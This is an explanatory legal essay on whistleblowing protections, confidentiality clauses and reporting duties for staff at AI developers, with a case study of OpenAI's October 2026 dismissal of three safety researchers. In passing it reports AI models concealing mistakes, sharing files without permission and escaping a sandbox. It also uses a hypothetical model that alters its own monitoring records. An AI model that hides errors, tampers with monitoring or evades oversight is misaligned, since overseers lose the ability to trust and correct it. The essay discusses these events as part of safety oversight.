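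In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, objecting that they made no exception for reporting securities violations, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* quotes one of them as saying the contracts "sent a message" that the company did not want staff talking to federal regulators. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. That answer did not fully address the complaint, because a confidentiality clause can keep someone from going to the SEC on its own.

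Rule 21F-17 would help the researcher only if the altered records related to investors, for instance because the company had assured them that its monitoring was reliable.

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives a person immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate any suspected violation of law. An employer must mention this immunity in any confidentiality agreement with an employee. If it doesn't, it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal trade-secret statute.

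The immunity lets the researcher show technical logs to her own lawyer before deciding what to do, which may be its most useful feature. But she must suspect a violation of law, so it doesn't cover reporting a danger she believes is lawful. It also doesn't cover disclosures to a newspaper, and it may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a company's claim against an insurance employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer, because he had not yet shown that he met the statute's conditions.

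Whistleblower statutes often prevent contracts from waiving the rights they grant. Employees of public companies cannot waive their rights under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and SB 53 and the federal AI whistleblower bill contain similar terms. These terms protect only the disclosures that each statute covers, so the same clause can be unenforceable against a researcher who writes to the Attorney General but enforceable if she writes to METR.

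California goes further for unlawful conduct. Section 12964.5 of its Government Code generally bars employers from using non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from disclosing information about "unlawful acts in the workplace", and it does not limit whom they may tell. The section grew out of concern about harassment and discrimination, but its wording is broader. It is unclear whether a false public statement about a model's safety would count as an act "in the workplace".

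In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a Michigan hospital broke the law merely by offering 11 laid-off employees severance agreements that forbade them to disparage the hospital or reveal the terms. The Board reasoned that such broad terms discourage employees from using their labour rights. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 but took no position on the Board's new reasoning. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had applied the decision broadly. The decision still stood, but new Board majorities often reverse rulings like it, so employees should check its status before relying on it.

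Even if fully applied, *McLaren Macomb* does not cover supervisors, and it protects criticism connected with working conditions more clearly than criticism of an AI model. A senior safety researcher who leads a team and signs a broad non-disparagement clause may have no American law to rely on if she calls her former employer careless, even if she draws only on public facts.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

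British law makes certain clauses void, but employees may obey a void clause anyway. In October 2026, Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had left Google DeepMind over Google's military work, published a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. The same day, the BBC reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had resigned and criticised Google despite a similar restriction. Current staff then checked their own contracts and some found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

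Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act voids any term that would prevent a protected disclosure. A researcher could report a danger to health or safety despite such a term, as long as she met the act's conditions. The section would not help her voice a general objection to military contracts. It also helps only employees who know about it and trust it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes one member of staff as saying that an unenforceable clause is there "to basically intimidate people".

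On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google then said it had removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts. IBTimes UK notes that existing contracts have not changed and new hires gain only the freedom to criticise Google after leaving. An English court might hold Google to its assurance, but staff who want certainty have good reason to ask for an amended contract.

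### Reporting policies at the main developers

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. The company expects staff to report conduct that might violate its policies, and asks them to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not resolved. Managers have a firmer responsibility to pass issues on promptly. The policy sets no penalty for silence, so it doesn't impose a full duty to report, although an at-will employer doesn't need a penalty clause to dismiss someone.

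OpenAI's policy goes further than SB 53 requires in some respects. It covers contractors as well as employees, and a safety concern can be about any risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Staff may go to any public body authorised to receive reports, which would include California's Office of Emergency Services, and they do not have to tell OpenAI first. Whether an employee could enforce these promises is less certain. California courts sometimes treat a company's policies as part of the employment contract, but employers commonly add disclaimers to prevent this.

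OpenAI's policy gives safety concerns a weaker procedure than misconduct reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. The Compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, or escalate the matter as far as a board committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. That is partly reasonable, because many safety disputes are disagreements about judgement and involve no wrongdoing. But a researcher who disagrees with a decision may be told only that the right people made it.

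OpenAI expects staff to report misconduct, and its examples of misconduct include "media leaks" and other unauthorised disclosures. Staff are therefore expected to report colleagues who leak to journalists, which helps to enforce the confidentiality rule. KJZZ reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, giving mishandling of sensitive information as its reason.

OpenAI's policy has an appendix for EU countries where the company has at least 50 employees, which acknowledges that the law there sometimes protects disclosures to the media. The policy has no equivalent passage for staff in California. It encourages staff in all locations to voice disagreement inside the company, but it neither forbids nor protects public criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

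The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's main document on catastrophic risk, commits it not to use non-disparagement terms that might stop or deter current, former or prospective staff from voicing safety concerns in public. If Anthropic does offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not prevent the person from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

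This commitment allows Anthropic to use non-disparagement clauses for other subjects, so a former employee might be free to call its monitoring careless but barred from criticising its treatment of staff. Confidentiality duties remain. The commitment also applies only to contracts. The policy promises not to retaliate against people who report possible breaches of it, but that promise does not cover people who criticise the company in public. The board can change the policy, though Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

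Anthropic used to include non-disparagement clauses by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It began removing them in June 2024. McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity and that everyone who had signed one could now say so. He added that the company would continue to honour its own obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

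Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, to the executive in charge of the policy or to at least one other executive who does not work under that person. The board receives quarterly updates, including on reports that Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version misleads readers. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes a channel for emergencies involving harmful use and a forum for general suggestions.

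| Company | Must staff report safety concerns? | Recipients in the published rules | Public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked to; managers must escalate | Managers, Compliance, anonymous line, public authorities | Not addressed, apart from leaks and the EU appendix |
| Anthropic | No; they may report breaches of its policy | Two or more executives, sometimes a board member | Non-disparagement clauses may not block safety concerns |
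| Google DeepMind | No public safety-reporting policy found | Senior leaders, through internal channels | Clause remains in existing UK contracts; Google says it will not enforce it against leavers |

Outsiders have trouble comparing the other developers' policies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025), a post from a disclosure campaign run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), stated that OpenAI was the only major developer with a public whistleblowing policy, and listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral as having none. Anthropic has since published part of its policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies, though there were few policies to compare it with. AIWI was still trying to find out how far Anthropic's policy covered contractors and what legal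 basis the company had for calling internal reports protected.

### OpenAI's system for reporting model incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for publishing what its staff notice about its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In some cases, models had concealed mistakes or shared files without permission.

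Any OpenAI employee may flag a possible incident, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, decide whether to publish it, and assign the case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

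If the researcher flagged the altered records, they could become public before California requires a developer to file a confidential report with the state. Once OpenAI has published a fact, it is no longer confidential, and an employee who has not signed a non-disparagement clause can cite it when she criticises the company. A confidential report under SB 53 does not allow her to do this.

The company still decides what to publish, though, and the most serious incidents seem likely to go on the track without a timetable. The system is also limited to the behaviour of models. The researcher could use it to flag the alteration, but her opinion that managers gave the model too much access is a criticism of people and would have to go through the ordinary policy.

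### The employer's case for confidentiality

When OpenAI published its policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and cited national security as a reason to prohibit disclosing such secrets (OpenAI, 2026). An employee who describes how a model escaped its sandbox may reveal a flaw that others can still exploit, and one who publishes details of a company's defences may help somebody steal its model weights.

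Companies also have commercial reasons for confidentiality rules. Trade-secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that let each employee decide what to publish could lose that protection. California does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, so when an engineer moves to a rival, confidentiality is one of the few protections her old employer has left. Engineers may also write less candidly about a model's faults if they expect their messages to be published.

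These are good reasons to keep model designs, weights and unrepaired security flaws secret, but weaker reasons to keep every internal discussion secret. The researcher could tell an evaluator that a model had altered its monitoring records without explaining how to build the model. But the evaluator would then ask how the model did it, and an honest answer might reveal how the monitoring works. A contract could meet most of the security objection by allowing disclosure to vetted evaluators who are themselves bound to secrecy.

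None of these reasons supports a ban on opinions based on public facts, because such opinions reveal nothing confidential. An employer can argue that readers give a former insider's opinion extra weight, and that the employer can't reply properly without disclosing confidential facts. That may justify a mutual promise of silence, negotiated and paid for at the end of a particular dispute, but not lifelong silence imposed on everyone who joins or leaves.

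### When a reporting rule makes employees liable

Even a whistleblowing policy with generous reporting channels can become a way of blaming staff. In *Organisational Whistleblowing Policies* (Journal of Business Ethics, 2008), Eva Tsahuridu and Wim Vandekerckhove contrasted two purposes that such policies may serve. A policy can make employees *responsible*, by letting them act on their own moral judgement at work, or *liable*, by giving managers a means of controlling them and protecting the organisation at their expense.

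Applied to the researcher's reporting clause, the argument runs like this:

1. She learns of a problem that she did not cause.
2. The clause requires her to report it.
3. If she stays silent, she breaks the company's rules.
4. When the problem becomes public, the company can point to its rule and to her breach.
5. Some of the blame then moves from the people who caused the problem to a person who saw it.

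A voluntary policy prevents this at the second step. She may still deserve moral criticism for staying silent, but the company has no rule under which it can punish her.

Silence sometimes deserves punishment. If a short email from the researcher could have prevented mass deaths, it would be strange to call her a mere witness. A mandatory rule may also help her, because she can tell an angry colleague that she had no choice. These arguments support a duty limited to serious and fairly clear dangers. The sample clause covers "any suspected safety problem", and at a company that tests unpredictable models, almost everyone suspects one. Nobody could report every suspicion, so a manager could find a breach in nearly any employee's past.

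The argument also depends on what duties managers have in return. If the company can dismiss the researcher for failing to report but nothing happens to a manager who ignores her report, the rule protects the company more than the public. OpenAI's published policy reduces this problem by giving managers the strongest responsibility to report and making retaliation punishable, but it sets no specific penalty for a manager who leaves a report unread.

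## Staff whose job is to report, and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

An employee can also lose legal protection by obeying a reporting rule, because judges often think of a whistleblower as someone who steps outside her ordinary work to reveal a problem. A safety researcher's ordinary work includes revealing problems. If she writes in her weekly risk report that a model altered its monitoring records, her employer can argue that she was only doing her job, and that managers must be free to judge how well she did it.

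Suppose a cleaner sees the same log on a screen and mentions it to the safety lead. Nobody asked him to, so he looks much more like a whistleblower. If a court accepted the employer's argument, he would have better protection than the researcher for passing on the same fact, although only she understood what it meant.

### What *Garcetti* and *Lane* decided

The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument for public employees in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos was a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles County. A defence lawyer told him that a deputy sheriff had obtained a search warrant with an inaccurate sworn statement. Ceballos visited the site and agreed. The statement described a long driveway, but it looked to him like a separate road, and he doubted that its surface could have shown the tyre tracks the deputy described. He wrote a memo recommending that his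 office drop the case, but his supervisors proceeded. He alleged that they retaliated by moving him to a lesser post in another courthouse and refusing him a promotion. They denied retaliating.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that public employees who make statements as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect those statements from an employer's discipline. Courts therefore do not apply the *Pickering* balancing test to such statements, however important the subject.

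Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that Ceballos wrote the memo only because of his job, so controlling it took away no freedom he would have had as a private citizen. Kennedy also argued that public offices need their official papers to be accurate and sensible, and that if every such paper could lead to a constitutional claim, judges would be supervising routine disagreements between managers and staff. He added that whistleblower statutes were available to people who exposed misconduct.

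Justice Stevens thought it "perverse" to give employees a reason to go public before talking to their superiors. Justice Souter would have protected official statements about serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety, and Connecticut's Supreme Court later used his approach in *Trusz*, the case of the property valuer. Justice Breyer noted that a prosecutor's profession and the Constitution can both require the prosecutor to speak about flawed evidence, and he thought the employer then has a weaker claim to control that speech. This reverses the paradox, because a duty that comes from outside the employer becomes a reason to protect the speaker.

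An employer might try to exploit *Garcetti* by writing a job description that requires staff to report every safety worry. Kennedy rejected that tactic, saying that courts must look at what the employee's work is in practice and that a formal job description does not settle the matter. The Ninth Circuit applied this in *Dahlia v. Rodriguez* (2013), where a detective in Burbank, California, had told county sheriff's investigators that colleagues had abused suspects. The court abandoned its earlier view that a general duty on police to expose wrongdoing was enough to defeat an officer's claim. It added that an employee who goes outside his chain of command is unlikely to be speaking as part of his job.

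*Lane v. Franks* (2014) set another limit. Edward Lane ran a youth programme at an Alabama community college. He dismissed a state legislator on the programme's payroll after finding that she was not turning up for work. Prosecutors charged her with fraud, and Lane testified against her under subpoena. The college's president later dismissed Lane and 28 others, citing the budget, then reversed all the dismissals except Lane's and one other.

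The Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment protected Lane's testimony. He had learned the facts at work, but giving evidence in court was not an ordinary part of his job. The Court asked whether the speech itself was ordinarily within an employee's duties, not whether it merely concerned them. It did not decide whether the same protection covers people who testify as a regular part of their work, such as police officers and laboratory analysts. Lane still could not recover damages from the president personally, because the law had been unclear when he was dismissed.

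Suppose an evaluator at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, concludes that a model is dangerous. If she writes this in her official test report and her director demotes her, *Garcetti* probably defeats her constitutional claim. If a court summons her to give the same opinion under oath, *Lane* probably protects her, unless she testifies routinely. If she writes it in a newspaper, she can at least ask a judge to weigh her interest against her agency's. She therefore has the least constitutional protection in her official report, where a mistake would do the least harm.

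### Duty speech in employment statutes

Staff at a private AI developer must rely on statutes instead of the First Amendment, but courts in some statutory cases have reasoned much as the *Garcetti* majority did.

The best-known example is the "manager rule". In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a company dismissed its personnel director 16 days after she warned that it might be breaking federal overtime law. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against her because she had been doing her job of keeping the company within the law. To be protected, she would have had to step outside that role and take a position against the company. The rule is partly reasonable, because an employer needs to know when an employee is asserting legal rights, and a company could hardly dismiss a bad compliance officer if every compliance memo counted as a legal complaint.

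Other courts have refused to apply the rule. In *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015), a counsellor in a hospital's employee assistance programme helped a colleague complain of sexual harassment, then told the hospital it was mishandling the complaint. He said the hospital dismissed him for not taking its side. The Fourth Circuit held that the manager rule does not apply in federal discrimination law, because it would discourage the people best placed to deal with discrimination. The same year, the Ninth Circuit declined to adopt the rule even in overtime law, though it treated a manager's duties as relevant to whether the employer had fair notice of a complaint.

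AI safety researchers resemble quality inspectors at nuclear sites more than they resemble personnel directors, because employers pay both researchers and inspectors to find faults that delay the work. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), the Ninth Circuit protected an inspector's internal reports, reasoning that inspectors cannot do their job under threat of dismissal. This seems the better view. An employer can still dismiss an inspector whose reports are careless if it can show that carelessness was the reason.

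In *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the main whistleblower statute for federal employees did not cover reports they made as part of their normal duties. Congress overrode that decision in 2012 but set a harder test for such reports. Since 2017 that test, in 5 U.S.C. 2302(f)(2), has applied only to employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing.

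An ordinary federal employee must show that her disclosure *contributed* to her punishment. She can often do this by showing that the official who punished her knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. An investigator who makes a disclosure in the normal course of her work must also prove that the official acted *in reprisal* for it, which requires evidence of motive. The evaluator at the Center could argue that the ordinary test applies to her because her job is to find dangers in models rather than wrongdoing. An auditor in an inspector general's office could not make that argument.

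In March 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, the lead sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced a bill on duty speech. Deleting the harder test would hold investigators to the same test as their colleagues, but no change to section 2302 would help staff at a private developer.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". New York's section 740 has similar wording, but SB 53's section 1107.1 does not.

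A developer could argue that the omission was deliberate, because legislators had a model for the wording and left those words out. The definition of a covered employee is a strong answer, because the section protects only people *responsible* for the risk of critical safety incidents, and telling a superior about that risk is a routine part of their work. If reports made as part of the job had no protection, the section would protect safety staff mainly when they warned about matters outside their work, which the Legislature can't have meant.

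The missing words matter most for a warning about a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of law, because only section 1107.1 covers such a warning. If a report alleges a violation, section 1102.5 also applies. The Legislature could remove the doubt by copying the clause from section 1102.5 into section 1107.1.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October 2026. Part of the dispute is about work that OpenAI had assigned. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

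In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They and their co-authors, including Wang, argued that companies should preserve this view into how a model makes decisions. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, wrote a draft proposal under which companies would not build such models, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel that included the company's chief scientist.

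By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let the evaluator METR investigate the Hugging Face breach and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. Korbak said he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The scope of the investigation caused some friction inside OpenAI. The company said its vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak said he had raised concerns that METR would get too little access.

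On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said that the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers' Signal chats with him were set to delete messages after a fixed time. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Koch (2026) and two other critics of OpenAI write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with outside evaluators.

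The three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons for dismissing them. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, Korbak wrote that the company cited the way he had communicated with METR, but told him this only verbally and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really dismissed because he had spent months warning about the loss of monitoring. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

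Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for her work and failed to remove it when she asked nearly a year earlier. She said that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody what was in it. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

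On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and three of its safety and advisory bodies (listed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They urged the company to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the safety field. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated with board members and top executives in their dealings with outsiders. Greenblatt has also denied leaking confidential information to the site.

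OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", praised the researchers' work and agreed that the industry should keep models open to monitoring. KJZZ reported that the company told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with the evaluator. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal for the messages but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice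 throughout Silicon Valley.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling, and they say it has never told them in writing. That makes its account hard to test, but it is weak evidence that the accusation was a pretext. Employers often keep the details of a dismissal private, and describing a leak precisely might repeat it. The researchers' denial is also hard to test, partly because some of the messages that could support it no longer exist. The two accounts may both be partly true, since OpenAI could have authorised Korbak's contact with METR and still sincerely objected to the channel he used.

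On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but no reply appears to be public. None of the three researchers appears to have sued.

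### How the case would fare under California law

If the three worked in California and decided to sue, they would first need to identify a protected disclosure. The table lists the communications that the researchers and the press have described, and whether each could qualify. The last row concerns two unnamed OpenAI employees who, according to the House letter, had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach.

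| Communication | Recipient on California's lists? | Does the content qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's messages to METR and Greenblatt | No | Makes no difference |
| Balesni's proposal, as he raised it with a senior executive | Probably | Doubtful |
| Korbak's internal concern that METR would get too little access | Probably | Doubtful |
| Wang's report that she had opened an executive's email | Probably | Very unlikely |
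| Two employees' warnings about poor monitoring during tests | Yes | Possibly |

METR was not a protected recipient, because California's lists leave out private evaluators. Korbak's lawyer could argue that METR was investigating at OpenAI's invitation, so telling METR was like telling the company. The argument has some merit, because companies often investigate themselves through outsiders such as law firms. But the statutes list a person with authority over the employee, or another *employee* who can investigate, and METR's staff were neither. Greenblatt is even harder to classify. He was a METR contractor and the chief scientist of another organisation, and he had written a proposal that Balesni supported, so even a message on an authorised topic might have gone to him in the wrong capacity.

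The researchers would do better to rely on what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak already does this, claiming that the company used his contact with METR as a pretext for punishing him for his internal warnings. The law can protect warnings made to executives, and such a claim could succeed even if OpenAI broke no promise about METR.

The content is then the main obstacle. A proposal to avoid a type of design is mostly advice about the future, while section 1102.5 protects information about violations of law. No law obliges a company to give an outside evaluator the access that Korbak wanted for METR. As safety staff, at least Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees under SB 53, so they could try to show that the new designs created a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The definition of such a risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and losing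 the ability to read a model's reasoning makes evasion harder to catch. But a court might find that a danger from a whole class of possible designs is not specific enough. Their case would be stronger if they had told a manager that a particular model was about to run with inadequate monitoring.

The two employees who complained about testing came closer to that. According to Constantin, they told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging violations of consumer protection law and a public nuisance. He accuses the company of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. These allegations are unproven, and a court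 would judge the two employees' belief by what they knew when they spoke. But the Attorney General's similar conclusion makes their belief harder to call unreasonable.

If the law protected any of these internal disclosures, section 1102.5 would protect them even though making them was part of the job. OpenAI could argue that reporting was part of the job only when the danger broke no law, where section 1107.1 leaves limited room for that argument. The clause about job duties does not add METR to the list of recipients, so it would not protect the messages to METR.

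Korbak's role would still be useful evidence. An employer that assigns someone to talk to an evaluator can't easily say it dismissed him for doing so. It has to identify another reason, such as a secret he revealed or a channel he was not allowed to use. If Korbak first linked a protected disclosure to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him for that other reason alone. A court would want to know whether OpenAI had told staff not to use Signal, and what it did about other employees who used disappearing messages. It would also ask about the others whom investigators questioned in September. If they had done the same things and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated Korbak differently.

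The 90-day presumption in section 1102.5 could also help Balesni, whose August proposal came well within that period, but only if the law protected the proposal.

The phone inspections raise a separate question under section 980 of California's Labor Code, which generally forbids employers to ask employees for access to personal messages, except those reasonably relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Investigating a suspected leak would probably fall within the exception, provided OpenAI used what it saw only for that investigation.

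Wang could also argue that OpenAI dismissed her for signing a petition in the summer that asked the U.S. government to slow AI development. Signing it probably counts as political activity under California law. But more than a thousand people at AI companies signed it, which makes it less likely that her signature was OpenAI's reason.

### Would an express duty to report have helped?

Korbak would have been much safer if OpenAI had adopted a rule in July that "staff working on the METR investigation must tell METR everything relevant to the causes of the breach." OpenAI could not have disciplined him for complying without contradicting its own instruction, and it would have had difficulty objecting that he spoke to METR too much.

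The rule would have protected Korbak less if it had ended with "using approved channels only, and excluding model architectures", as a careful company lawyer would have wanted. His Signal messages would then have broken a written rule, even if they contained only facts he had to share. He could also have been blamed for leaving something out, while a colleague with no connection to the investigation would have faced neither risk.

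An express duty would not have helped Balesni's proposal, which concerned future models rather than the causes of the breach. Nor would it have helped Wang, whose stated offence did not involve METR. By her account, she reported her own mistake at once, as a duty to report security incidents would have required. Unless such a duty came with a promise not to punish the person reporting, it would have made her provide the evidence against herself.

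It also matters whether the employer or the law imposes the duty. A duty in the employer's own policy tends to bring an employee's speech under the employer's control, and the employer can narrow the policy or say that the employee misread it. A legal duty can remove some of that control, which is close to Breyer's point about the prosecutor. If a statute had required Korbak to tell METR what he knew, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the permission, and he would have had a good argument, along the lines of *Tameny*, that dismissing him for obeying the statute violated public policy.

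The researchers' letter, quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the commentator thezvi, asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". This would be a more modest step than a duty to report. Clear rules would protect staff who don't leak and make it easier to discipline those who do. If current employees made the same request together, labour law would probably protect them, since rules about whom they may talk to at work are working conditions.

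### What Anthropic's staff may tell METR

Anthropic published terms for this kind of contact two weeks after the dismissals, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

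Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The six can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic can have material removed only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

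The important term for staff is that Anthropic encourages employees to share information in conversations with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. According to Hindustan Times, the company excludes some categories of information, including "model architectures", because it sees a high risk of leaks. An engineer at Anthropic who tells METR about a badly run test can therefore point to a published invitation to do so. Korbak was assigned to work with METR, but he and OpenAI disagree about what the assignment allowed.

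The exception covers the subject that worried the OpenAI researchers. Suppose an Anthropic engineer thinks a planned design would make a model's reasoning unreadable. She may presumably tell METR that the model's reasoning has become harder to follow, since that is how the model behaves, but explaining which part of the design causes this would reveal architecture. Without that explanation, METR would know there was a problem but might not learn whether Anthropic could fix it. She would also have to decide during the conversation which details describe behaviour and which describe architecture.

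Anthropic has a good reason for the exception, because an evaluator who works with several developers could pass one company's design to another without meaning to. METR's access may also make up for some of what staff hold back, since six people with internal tools can find evidence for themselves. A narrower exception would let staff tell a few named evaluators about design features that affect monitoring, and the evaluators could use the information in their assessment but not publish it.

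Anthropic's terms for METR do not apply to every safety organisation. A lower tier of evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so an employee who may tell METR something may not be free to tell other outside evaluators. OpenAI has also run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

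Encouraging staff to talk also does not give them a legal claim if they are punished for it. If Anthropic changed its mind and dismissed the engineer for something she told METR, California's whistleblower statutes would protect that conversation no more than they protected Korbak's. She would have to rely on the company's published statements, which a court might not treat as a promise. Legislators could protect such conversations, without also protecting disclosures to newspapers, by adding evaluators that the developer itself brought in to the statutes' lists of recipients.

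## How a duty to report can silence people

A duty to report can reduce discussion of safety within a company, even though it forbids nobody to speak. A safety researcher learns much of what she knows from colleagues who mention worries before they are sure of them, and some of them will stop if she has to report whatever she hears. Even a law that protected every conversation between staff and evaluators would not prevent this, because it would help only people who had something to tell.

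### What a chilling effect is

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful or wanted speech because they fear a sanction or its side effects. The classic analysis is *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) by the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Schauer was worried about laws that deter speech they were not aimed at. He excluded cases in which a law deters only what it was meant to deter, such as a law against death threats that stops people making them. Youn (2013), in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, likewise defines the chilling effect as an indirect effect in which a government action deters a speaker from exercising her First Amendment rights.

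Schauer traced the effect to error and uncertainty. Courts sometimes get the facts wrong or misapply a rule, and people can't be sure in advance how a vague rule applies to them. Someone whose speech is lawful therefore still risks punishment. If *p* is the chance that she will be punished and *L* is what she would lose, she will speak only if speaking is worth more to her than *p* × *L*. If she sees a 5% chance of losing a job worth $500,000 to her, her expected loss is $25,000, and few people would value a casual remark at lunch that highly.

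*Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), which the First Amendment Encyclopedia lists among the cases that developed the doctrine, shows how a vague rule can silence people. Washington State required its employees to swear that they did not belong to a subversive organisation. The oath was so vague that a conscientious teacher might have avoided harmless meetings just to be safe, and the Supreme Court struck it down.

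Schauer argued that because courts can't avoid all mistakes, the law should lean towards the less harmful kind. He thought wrongly punishing speech did more harm than wrongly tolerating it, so legal rules should favour the speaker, much as criminal trials favour the accused.

A duty to report complicates this reasoning because it punishes silence. A vague duty may lead some staff to file many reports and others to stay silent. An employee who knows of a problem but isn't sure whether she has to report it can protect herself by reporting too much. One who only suspects a problem can protect herself by not finding out, and her colleagues can protect themselves by not telling her.

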